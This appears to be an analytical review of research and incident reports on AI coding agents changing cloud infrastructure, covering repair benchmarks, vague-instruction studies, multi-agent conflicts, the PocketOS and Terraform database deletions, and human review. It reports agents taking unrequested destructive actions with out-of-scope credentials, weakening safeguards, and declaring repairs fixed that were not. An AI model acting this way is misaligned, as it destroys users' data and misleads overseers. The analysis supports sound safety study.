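A benchmark can also accept a repair that fixes nothing. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its repair scenarios. According to *SREGym*, a script that keeps restarting the application can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair tasks, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect. SREGym instead checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. But the paper doesn't describe a restart or a waiting period before the check, so the benchmark may still accept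 some repairs that wouldn't last.

Incident-Arena (Fu and colleagues, October 2026) has 20 tasks on three applications: a business management system, an online shop and an imitation of the chat program Slack. After the agent says it has finished, the service must stay within its normal limits for three minutes under fresh traffic. The repair must also survive a restart or a recurrence of whatever triggered the fault. An attempt fails if the agent damaged protected data or changed a setting outside the task's permitted scope.

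The study tested ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, for 3,000 attempts in total. The paper gives the best pass rate as 64.3% in its abstract, 65% in its conclusion and 60.0% in its task-by-task results. Only the 60.0% figure matches the published counts, in which GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort passed 36 of 60 attempts. Across all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of attempts (95% interval 43% to 74%), and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 54%. Among the eight models with five effort levels, the average pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

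In about 40% of the failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. In roughly as many, the agent stopped while the service was still outside its normal limits. Some attempts had both problems.

In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these attempts passed. About half of the others failed only because the service hadn't recovered, for example because a queue was still draining or the agent hadn't removed duplicate records left by the fault. Nearly all the remaining attempts failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after the repair. In 38 attempts, it corrected the size of a database connection pool and later raised it above the permitted maximum.

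Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should verify its repair under load and then leave it alone. The delay may be a symptom of the failure, which weakens the evidence for this advice. An agent may keep working because it can see that something is still wrong. Comparing attempts at the same task, as the researchers did, doesn't rule this out.

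A smaller experiment shows how an agent can check its work and still be wrong. The researchers altered one task so that a hidden process broke the database again about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write that succeeded just before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 attempts. Repeating the test write for several seconds would probably have exposed the problem.

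## Experiments with vague instructions and conflicting changes

The tests so far mostly gave an agent a clear job and checked whether it finished. A request like "Delete the old build disk" is vague if three disks fit the description, and an agent that picks one without asking may delete something the user needs. A clear request can also go wrong if another agent is changing the same resource. Researchers studied both situations in 2026, but tested vague requests much more thoroughly than conflicts between agents.

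### One task in 32 wordings

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, which has 69 families of DevOps (building, releasing and running software) tasks, such as deleting a stale branch, rolling back a release and raising a processor quota. Each family has one environment, one correct action and 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts in total. Only the wording changes within a family, so it should explain any consistent difference in behaviour.

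The wording varies in how clearly it states the intended action, how clearly it identifies the target, and the blast radius. Action and target clarity have four levels each, and those for the target range from a unique full name to a phrase that fits several objects. Blast radius has two levels, a contained setting and a shared or production one. The prompts below are invented examples that apply these definitions to a disk on Azure.

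| What changes | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing is vague | Delete the disk build-07 in the dev resource group. |
| Target slightly vague | Delete Alex's build disk in the dev resource group. |
| Target very vague | Delete the old build disk. |
| Intent vague | The disk build-07 in the dev resource group is costing us money. Can you sort it out? |
| Target and intent vague | The old build disk is costing us money. Can you sort it out? |
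| Larger blast radius | Delete the disk build-07 in the shared production resource group. |

An instruction can be vague about the action or the resource. An agent asked to "sort out" a named disk could delete it or move it to cheaper storage. If the instruction is to delete "the old build disk", the agent may find several disks that fit the description.

After each run, a script checks what changed in the environment against lists of what the agent should and shouldn't have changed. The run is a safe success if the agent made only the intended change. It has a wrong target if the agent changed another object, such as a neighbouring disk. It is overscoped if the agent's action was broader or more destructive than necessary, such as deleting a whole resource group to remove one disk. A run with at least one of these faults is an overstep. Most wrong-target runs were also overscoped.

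### How often agents overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested three models in three coding agents: OpenCode, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows percentages of all runs, except in the column on runs in which the agent acted.

| Agent and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep, of runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
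| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |

The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives the second range but leaves out the fact that it covers only those runs. DeepSeek overstepped most often overall because it acted most often. When it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than Haiku in Claude Code.

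These figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because only two of the 32 wordings are fully explicit about both the action and the target, and real requests are presumably clearer on average.

The next table shows the effect of each kind of vagueness by comparing the clearest wording with the vaguest. For blast radius, it compares the contained setting with the shared one. The results pool the five configurations, with extra weight on DeepSeek. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

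| What varies | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

If three disks fit the description and nothing else distinguishes them, even a perfect agent can't know which one the user meant, so the fall in safe success from 67.9% to 8.6% doesn't show that agents became less skilled. They should have made no change in such cases, but with the vaguest targets they still acted in 59.5% of runs. They changed a wrong object in about 45% of all runs with those wordings, compared with about 7% when the instruction named the target.

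Haiku in Claude Code became more cautious as instructions became vaguer, acting in 65.3% of runs when the target was named and 36.4% with the vaguest instructions. DeepSeek's rate hardly changed.

Even when the prompt named the target, the agent overstepped in about a third of the runs where it acted. Three quarters of these prompts were vague about the action, which probably explains some of the overstepping. In some of the other cases, the agent's choice may have been defensible, because the scoring accepts only one safe action per task.

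The small effect of blast radius is worrying, since a sensible operator would be more careful in production. But the experiment was a fairly weak test. It had only two levels of blast radius, and the environment was the same in both, so an agent that looked around would have found no more signs of danger at the higher level. A real production account may have labels, traffic and other users' resources that make the risk more obvious.

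### Tasks on running infrastructure

Overscope was most common in tasks on running systems. It occurred in 77.2% of all runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, and in 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks. In the other seven areas, it ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. Deleting a branch affects one object, but changing a quota, an alert or a traffic rule means editing settings that may also cover other services. The agents were no more likely to hold back on these tasks. Another 12.6% of the infrastructure runs were safe successes, so agents must have acted in about 90% of them, compared with roughly 65% across the benchmark.

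The 77.2% is a rough figure, though, because this area has so few task families that a few unusual tasks could shift the result a lot. According to the paper's limitations section, there were only three families, but the paper's task list has seven, and the benchmark's total of 69 requires all seven. The listed tasks include pausing automatic scaling and releasing a stale Terraform lock, but no family in the benchmark creates or deletes a VM.

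### What makes an agent ask

When agents didn't act, they rarely refused outright. Instead, they asked a question or stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Both the model and the surrounding software affected what they did. Haiku asked often in both OpenCode and Claude Code, and DeepSeek almost never asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode.

Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it, and they advise users to choose software with such a tool. They didn't test this explanation, and the two programs differ in other ways.

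The extra questions also didn't reduce oversteps. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, while its safe success rate was ten percentage points lower in Codex. In Codex, it seems to have asked more often on tasks it would otherwise have done correctly. The test doesn't show how many of those tasks would have succeeded if a user had answered.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the software running the model matters. It tested agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted runs in which the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Asking first did not obviously reduce task completion. Across the three models tested in both programs, OpenHands completed 74.8%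 of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%. However, the OpenHands results leave out runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is.

*DelegationBench* (2026) separates requests for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?") from requests for approval ("May I permanently delete this file?"). In UnderSpecBench, agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, probably because "Which disk?" is easy to ask. Vague intent had a less consistent effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest.

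When a change has a larger blast radius, the agent needs approval rather than missing information. The larger blast radius raised the same agent's rate of asking only from 42.0% to 47.1%. This small rise is probably real, given about 1,100 prompts at each level, although Ji and colleagues call the rate flat.

### Stronger models

Two of the three models tested in UnderSpecBench, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small models from late 2025. Nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on stronger models. The agents worked in containers, with imitations of heavier services such as Kubernetes, and could make changes without a confirmation step.

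Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November, they ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max, each in a different coding agent, on 128 tasks from a related DevOps benchmark. When requests named their targets, each agent proposed an out-of-scope action at most 3% of the time. With the broadest wording, the agents running Sonnet and Qwen each did so 31% of the time, and the one running GPT-5.5 did so 75%. Each figure comes from only 32 requests.

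The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and software component the agent could touch. In 384 runs with this sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The sentence came from the answer key, so it was always complete, whereas a busy user's instructions won't be. Most of the earlier violations broke rules that neither the request nor the tools had revealed, so even a better model would have had to ask about them.

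Current models are good at noticing ambiguity if their tools reveal it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests for irreversible actions, such as cancelling a reservation for a named person when two reservations matched. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted when the search listed both matches, or when it listed one and gave a count of two. The 36 earlier agents acted an average of 20% of the time when the search listed both matches and 54% when it listed one and gave the count.

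When the search returned only the first match, the three newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when only one reservation existed, because nothing in the result indicated that there was another. In a simulated shop, two of the newest models changed the wrong customer's records in about a fifth of conversations for the same reason. A list of VMs could mislead an agent in the same way if it covered only one region or stopped after the first page.

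A warning that more records may exist made the newest models stop in most runs, but they also stopped when there was only one record. Providing an accurate count or a complete list keeps them from stopping unnecessarily.

Current models, however, seldom asked about other missing details in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer. Its simulated users often left out requirements when they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all the models, 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

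### Two agents and one virtual machine

Clear instructions don't help if two people give agents incompatible ones. Li and colleagues describe an example in which agent A has to delete a VM permanently and agent B has to replace it. Both tasks involve deleting the VM, so the result depends on which agent's deletion reaches the provider first.

- If B's deletion arrives first, A gets an error because the VM no longer exists. B creates the new VM. A is still retrying, so it deletes the replacement.
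- If A's deletion arrives first, B gets the error. It sees that the VM is gone and creates a new one, so a machine that A's user wanted gone is running again.

This is an illustration, not an experiment, and the first outcome happens only if A keeps retrying after it learns that the VM doesn't exist. If A took "not found" as success, it would stop, and the replacement would survive in both cases. Whether the machine exists therefore depends on how the agents handle an error message, when the two users should have settled it between them. Neither agent can learn from the error that somebody else has a different plan.

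In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a subtler conflict on a live Kubernetes cluster. One agent was repairing three services that ran a faulty software image, while a second agent was preparing a trial copy of one of them for a later release. The second agent read the service's image and created the copy about two seconds before the first agent repaired the service, so the copy had the faulty image.

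Both agents reported success. The repair agent's final check showed the new copy, but the agent treated it as outside its task. The copy wasn't running yet, so it would not have triggered an alarm until the release sent users to it. On ten workloads designed to produce conflicts, agents without coordination passed 13% of trials.

### Views, locks and reservations in CloudWeaver

Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver to prevent such conflicts. It sits between the agents and the provider's API and keeps a map of the customer's resources. The map shows how the resources depend on one another, who owns them and which requests changed them. Each agent session sees only its own resources and those that others have explicitly shared with it.

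When an agent sends an API call, CloudWeaver checks it against that session's view and works out what the call would affect. It then tries to obtain locks and reserve capacity, and forwards the call to the provider only if this succeeds.

A lock stops other operations from interfering with a resource. To create a VM, CloudWeaver takes an exclusive lock on the new VM and its network interface, and a weaker "intention" lock on the subnet, virtual network and region that contain them. Several operations can hold intention locks on one subnet, so two agents can create VMs there at the same time. Deleting the subnet needs an exclusive lock, which CloudWeaver won't grant until both creations have finished.

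Capacity reservations deal with limits such as quotas. Suppose a region has eight virtual cores left, and two agents request VMs with six and four cores. Either VM would fit alone, but together they need ten cores. CloudWeaver reserves six cores for the first VM, so it can stop the second request before it reaches Azure. If the first creation fails, the six cores become available again. The same method covers the free addresses in a subnet and the number of VMs that may share a disk.

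CloudWeaver can reject a blocked call, queue it or retry it, depending on the operator's policy. It also tells the agent which resource is in conflict and what the blocking operation is for. In the VM example, if the two deletions overlapped, the blocked agent would learn of the other agent's plan and could consult its user.

The protection seems incomplete, however, because CloudWeaver coordinates individual API calls, and replacing a VM takes at least two. Once B has created the new VM, it no longer holds any locks, and the paper doesn't explain what would stop A from deleting that VM. A might learn of the change from the map's history of requests, but only if it checked.

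Treating the whole replacement as one unit would close this gap, but *Position* (2026), a paper on coordination between agents, points out that larger units make conflicts more likely and are harder to undo. Lyu and colleagues tested holding locks for an agent's entire task. Agents think for seconds or minutes between actions, so others had to wait, and the agents blocked each other 0.81 times per trial. The work finished only 1.04 times as fast as when the agents took turns.

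The paper's own system, CoAgent, lets agents keep working and notifies them when something they have read changes. The notified agent then decides which of its steps to redo. Agents using CoAgent were 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns, and almost as accurate. CoAgent would also suit the trial-copy conflict, which CloudWeaver's locks probably wouldn't catch because the two agents changed different objects.

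Leaving agents to manage locks themselves looks unwise. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models simulated office and operations work in which other agents supplied contradictory information. Even the leading models failed more than 58% of the closing steps, often because they did not release a shared lock or hand over the task. In a cloud account, an agent that failed to release a lock could leave a resource locked after finishing with it.

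### Six API calls on Azure

CloudWeaver's published test replays six Azure API calls from three sessions and involves no AI agents. Session A creates a resource group and a virtual network, and session C creates a separate group and network. Sessions A and B then each add a subnet to A's network at the same time. Azure doesn't allow this because both calls change the same parent network.

| Method | Time | Calls that succeeded |
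|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 33.03 s | 6 of 6 |
| All ready calls in parallel | 18.33 s | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 s | 6 of 6 |

CloudWeaver ran the two subnet calls one after the other and C's calls in parallel with them, which took 22.6% less time than running everything in sequence. Li and colleagues also proved that CloudWeaver's locking protocol can't deadlock. The proof doesn't show that its rules capture every restriction Azure imposes, and developers would have to write and maintain rules for each provider.

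The test leaves out the obvious alternative of running the calls in parallel and retrying the one that failed. Six calls took 33 seconds in sequence, or about 5.5 seconds each, so a retry might have brought the parallel total to roughly 24 seconds, slightly less than CloudWeaver's. Retrying would have worked here because both sessions could have their subnet. It doesn't work when one agent is trying to delete a VM and another is trying to restore it, and Li and colleagues haven't yet tested CloudWeaver on that case.

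## Reports from production systems

An agent's mistakes in a production account reach customers, unlike its mistakes in the experiments. Reports from companies can establish that a failure happens in production, and a detailed report can trace the steps that led to it. These reports can't show how often the failure happens, because people rarely write about changes that went well.

The most useful reports come from the person who ran the agent or the company that hosted the resources. Two deletions in 2026 have such reports. A third case, from December 2025, is less certain, because the evidence consists of claims by unnamed sources and a denial by Amazon.

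### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database on Railway, a cloud hosting company, until an agent deleted the database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the deletion the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's version three days later. Between them, they establish the following sequence:

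1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tries out changes before they go live.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a disk that stores a service's data.
3. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
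4. The agent sent Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that the deletion happened on 25 April, but Crane's post dates it to the day before he wrote the post, 24 April, as does AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Leib also describes Cursor as Railway's product, although it belongs to a separate company.

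The agent made at least three mistakes. It took a destructive step that nobody had requested, it used a credential meant for another purpose, and it didn't check which environment the volume belonged to.

It's less clear whether the agent meant to delete a staging volume and deleted the wrong one. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the conversation, and it may not match what led to the action. The request itself is better evidence, and both Crane and Railway published it.

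In its explanation, the agent also cited a rule against destructive commands. As quoted, the rule covers git, a program that tracks versions of code, and doesn't mention disks or databases. A careful engineer would have applied the same caution to a disk. The rule was only text in the model's input, so it couldn't block the call.

### Tokens, delays and backups at Railway

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that every token had full powers, and that he hadn't known a token for web domains could delete data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick when creating a token.

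They are partly talking about different limits. Railway let customers restrict where a token worked, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do. A token that worked only in staging would have protected the production database. But to manage the live service's domains, Crane would presumably have needed a token that worked in production. Apart from permissions for third-party apps, Abdelwahab doesn't describe any way to let a token manage domains but not delete volumes.

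Railway's API also deleted volumes immediately, whereas customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, on Railway's forum, confirms this difference. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Accounts of the backups also conflict. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and he quoted a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

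According to Abdelwahab, the API call only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. Crane couldn't restore backups he couldn't see, so their existence made little practical difference to PocketOS until Railway's staff stepped in.

Railway recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane confirmed this on Sunday, and that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane's first post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, describes three months of data as gone, so accounts based on that post alone overstate the final loss. The 30-minute figure excludes more than a day in which PocketOS had no recent data.

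### A Terraform state file from another computer

In the second case, the user, Alexey Grigorev, saw the destructive command and let it run. He teaches Terraform and founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and machine learning. He described the loss of the production database in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and later gave more detail in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

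On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website on AWS. The agent advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it. He instead added the site to the project that ran his course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had forgotten the project's state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and planned to create everything again. He told Rootly he had expected five or six new resources, but the plan had about a hundred. The agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission, so it was already applying the plan when he stopped it.

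Some duplicate resources now existed alongside the real ones. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he fetched his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources.

The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder. This replaced the new state file, which listed the duplicates, with the old one, which listed the production resources. Grigorev didn't notice, and the agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file, because this would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one.

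The command would have removed only duplicates before the swap, but it ran afterwards and removed the course platform's database, private network, load balancers and application cluster. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

The agent's main error was to replace the state file and then run a command that depended on it, without checking what the file listed. Grigorev's instruction to leave production alone should have prompted that check. His approval doesn't make this purely a human error, because he thought he was approving the deletion of duplicates.

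Even so, Grigorev blames himself, saying he would have understood the danger if he had unpacked the archive and run the command by hand. His project setup also made the mistake much more damaging. One state file covered the development system, the production system and the new site, so one command could delete all three. The database had no deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks attempts to delete it.

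Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but it had disappeared from his account. He hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS could also delete its automated backups. To get help quickly, he had to upgrade his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the restored database had 1,943,200 rows.

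In both cases, a single command or API call deleted the customer's data and the backups he was counting on, and recovery depended on the hosting company's staff. Before the recovery, Grigorev considered that his data might be gone permanently, and Crane began rebuilding his by hand.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In the third case, AWS Cost Explorer failed in one of Amazon's two mainland China regions in mid-December 2025. Customers use the service to track their spending on Amazon's cloud.

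The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The sources said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment." The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* also reports their claims.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had asked about it. The company has since required a second engineer to review access to production. Amazon didn't say in its published reply how long the interruption lasted.

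Amazon also told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Users can change which actions need approval. Amazon's statement doesn't establish whether Kiro asked in this case or what the engineer saw before the deletion.

Both explanations can be true. The access controls explain why a tool running under that role could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right about the permissions when it argues that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or a manual change. But an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it, whereas an agent can choose to delete it without being given that step.

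The size of the agent's error is hard to judge without the instructions and the command log. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to repair a disposable test system, so Kiro may have applied a reasonable method to the wrong kind of system. An engineer may also have approved the replacement. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions of events as allegations, which seems fair.

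The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools in the same month. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

### Counting the cases

The failure rate of agents in production, measured as the share of their changes that were harmful, cannot be calculated. Neither the number of harmful changes nor the total number of changes is known.

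Most failures are probably never published. Companies have little reason to publicise failures they fixed quietly, and some failures go unnoticed, such as a firewall rule that admits too much traffic but hasn't yet led to an attack. Crane and Grigorev, who chose to publish, both run small businesses, whereas a large company's lawyers might advise against it.

Some published cases may not involve an agent. In October 2026, Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reported a claim by unnamed sources that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*).

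The count also depends on who decides that AI was a cause. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that this reference was gone before a meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. A database based on the first version of the documents would include more AI incidents than one based on Amazon's statement.

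The largest collection, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, has the same weaknesses. It covers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security software, including a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies worry about them. Its summary gives no selection criteria, and the cases concern business AI systems in general. Readers therefore can't tell from the total how many of the agents changed cloud resources, or how thoroughly Cyera checked each story.

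Even a perfect list of 188 cases wouldn't provide a rate of damage without the total number of changes. If the cases came from a million changes, about one change in 5,300 caused damage; if they came from a billion, about one in 5.3 million did. The wrong-target rates from the experiments with vague instructions can't substitute for this missing rate.

For the same reason, the cases don't show which agents are more reliable. Claude models were involved in both of the well-documented deletions, but that may only be because many people use them for this work. Comparing agents with engineers would require a comparable count of the databases that engineers delete by mistake.

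### Forced deletions on a shared cluster

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a log of commands that agents and people ran on Harvard University's shared computing cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Researchers use the cluster for large calculations, so the log covers files and programs, not cloud accounts.

Agents and people share the same user accounts there, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer who issued each command. They attributed a command to an agent if it came from a program that a known agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, had started, and to a person if it came from an interactive terminal with no agent behind it. They excluded all other commands.

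The table shows three kinds of command that can destroy work. `rm -f` deletes files without asking for confirmation. The git commands discard uncommitted changes. The last two columns give the ratio of agent commands to human commands, first in total and then per user. The ratios for stopping processes and the total ratio for git are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Command | By agents | By people | Ratio in total | Ratio per user |
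|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -f` | 23,655 | 5,458 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Stopping a process | 5,612 | 24 | 234 | 13 |
| Discarding changes in git | 1,726 | 141 | 12 | 1.8 |

Agents issued 4.3 times as many forced deletions as people did. The study didn't record whether anybody wanted the deleted files, so this ratio doesn't measure harm. An agent that writes ten temporary scripts and removes them all adds ten deletions to the count without doing any damage. Agents also have a practical reason to prefer `rm -f`, because a confirmation prompt can leave an unattended program stuck. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database with a single API call, which a count of `rm -f` commands would have missed.

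The ratio also depends heavily on the denominator. The per-user figures cover only users with at least one such command: 235 agent users and 306 people for `rm -f`. But agent users made up only 19.5% of the observed population. If that share applies to the same group of people, the average agent user issued about 18 times as many forced deletions as the average person without an agent.

Counting per command has the opposite effect. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, about 21 times the 0.17 for people. If both groups had been active for equally long, an agent with 21 times as many commands and 5.6 times as many forced deletions would have used `rm -f` in roughly a quarter of the share of commands that people did. This estimate is rough because the groups probably weren't active for equally long, but much of the raw difference could reflect how many commands agents issue.

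The comparison may also be skewed because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, people who use agents may do different work from people who don't. Software development, for example, probably involves more temporary files than submitting a prepared calculation. The monitoring program also checked for running commands only five times a second, so it could miss commands that started and finished between checks, as deletions of small files often do. The researchers think this shouldn't bias the results, but it could if one group tended to delete larger folders, because those deletions take longer and are easier to detect.

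Another figure in the study is closer to a count of errors. Agents sometimes use a command of the form `rm -rf $VAR/`, where a variable names the folder to delete. In 3.5% of uses, the variable was empty, so the command became an instruction to delete the entire file system, which is almost certainly never what the user wanted. This may have done little damage, because current Linux versions of `rm` normally refuse to delete the top-level directory. The paper doesn't report any losses from it.

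The study also shows that the conditions behind the PocketOS deletion exist elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed API keys in about three weeks. Agents can leave keys in command histories, job scripts and logs, where other users or agents can find them. The researchers also saw agents respond to errors by weakening safeguards, for instance by giving every user full access to a file or turning off the check that a server is genuine.

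### How many changes agents now make

In 2026, *The Agentic Infrastructure Era*, by the vendor Pulumi, reported that language models made 20% of the infrastructure deployments on Pulumi's platform, up from "virtually zero" a year earlier. Pulumi expected the share to pass 50% before the end of the year. These figures are the best available hint of how many deployments agents make, a number needed to calculate their failure rate.

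Pulumi sells tools for this kind of work, including its own infrastructure agent, and published the 20% figure while launching new features for agents. It doesn't explain how it identifies deployments made by a language model, or whether the figure includes deployments that an agent prepared and a person approved. Its customers may also have adopted agents sooner than most, so the figure may not apply to cloud computing as a whole.

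A share of deployments doesn't measure the share of resources or risk, because one deployment might create a test bucket and another might replace a company's main database. A change in how one very large customer works could also move the overall percentage considerably. Pulumi says one customer, the security company Wiz, makes 100,000 deployments a day.

Still, the claim suggests that agents are changing real infrastructure on a large scale, and that most of these changes don't end in a publicly reported disaster. That is weak evidence of reliability, because a deployment can go wrong without being reported publicly. Pulumi presumably knows how many deployments by agents failed or had to be reversed, and how this compares with deployments by people, but its post doesn't include either figure.

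Rapid growth also makes the number of incidents a poor measure of whether agents are getting better. If agents' share of a constant number of deployments rose from 1% to 20% in a year, and each agent deployment became half as likely to cause damage, agents would still cause ten times as many incidents as the year before.

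## What human review and automatic checks can catch before a change

Human review is most valuable for changes that nobody can undo. An engineer can correct a wrong machine size later, but can recover the contents of a deleted disk only from a surviving backup. A reviewer may also know things the agent can't find out, such as which team still uses the disk. In the PocketOS case, an engineer who looked up the identifier before approving the deletion would have seen that the volume belonged to production.

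The main objection to human review is that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. If that is true, review adds delay but little safety.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

The usual evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file, and users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, and Ji and colleagues cite the figure as a sign of the pressure to ask for fewer confirmations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026. That month, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second language model, called a classifier, decides in the user's place whether each action may run.

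Neither the 93% nor the 97% alone shows careless approval, because most commands are presumably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them. In an invented example, a company's agents propose 200 infrastructure changes a month, of which 10 are faulty. A reviewer who caught all 10 and never rejected a sound change would still approve 95% of the proposals.

| Share of faults caught | Changes rejected | Approval rate | Faults let through |
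|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 96% | 2 |
| 40% | 4 | 98% | 6 |
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 10 |

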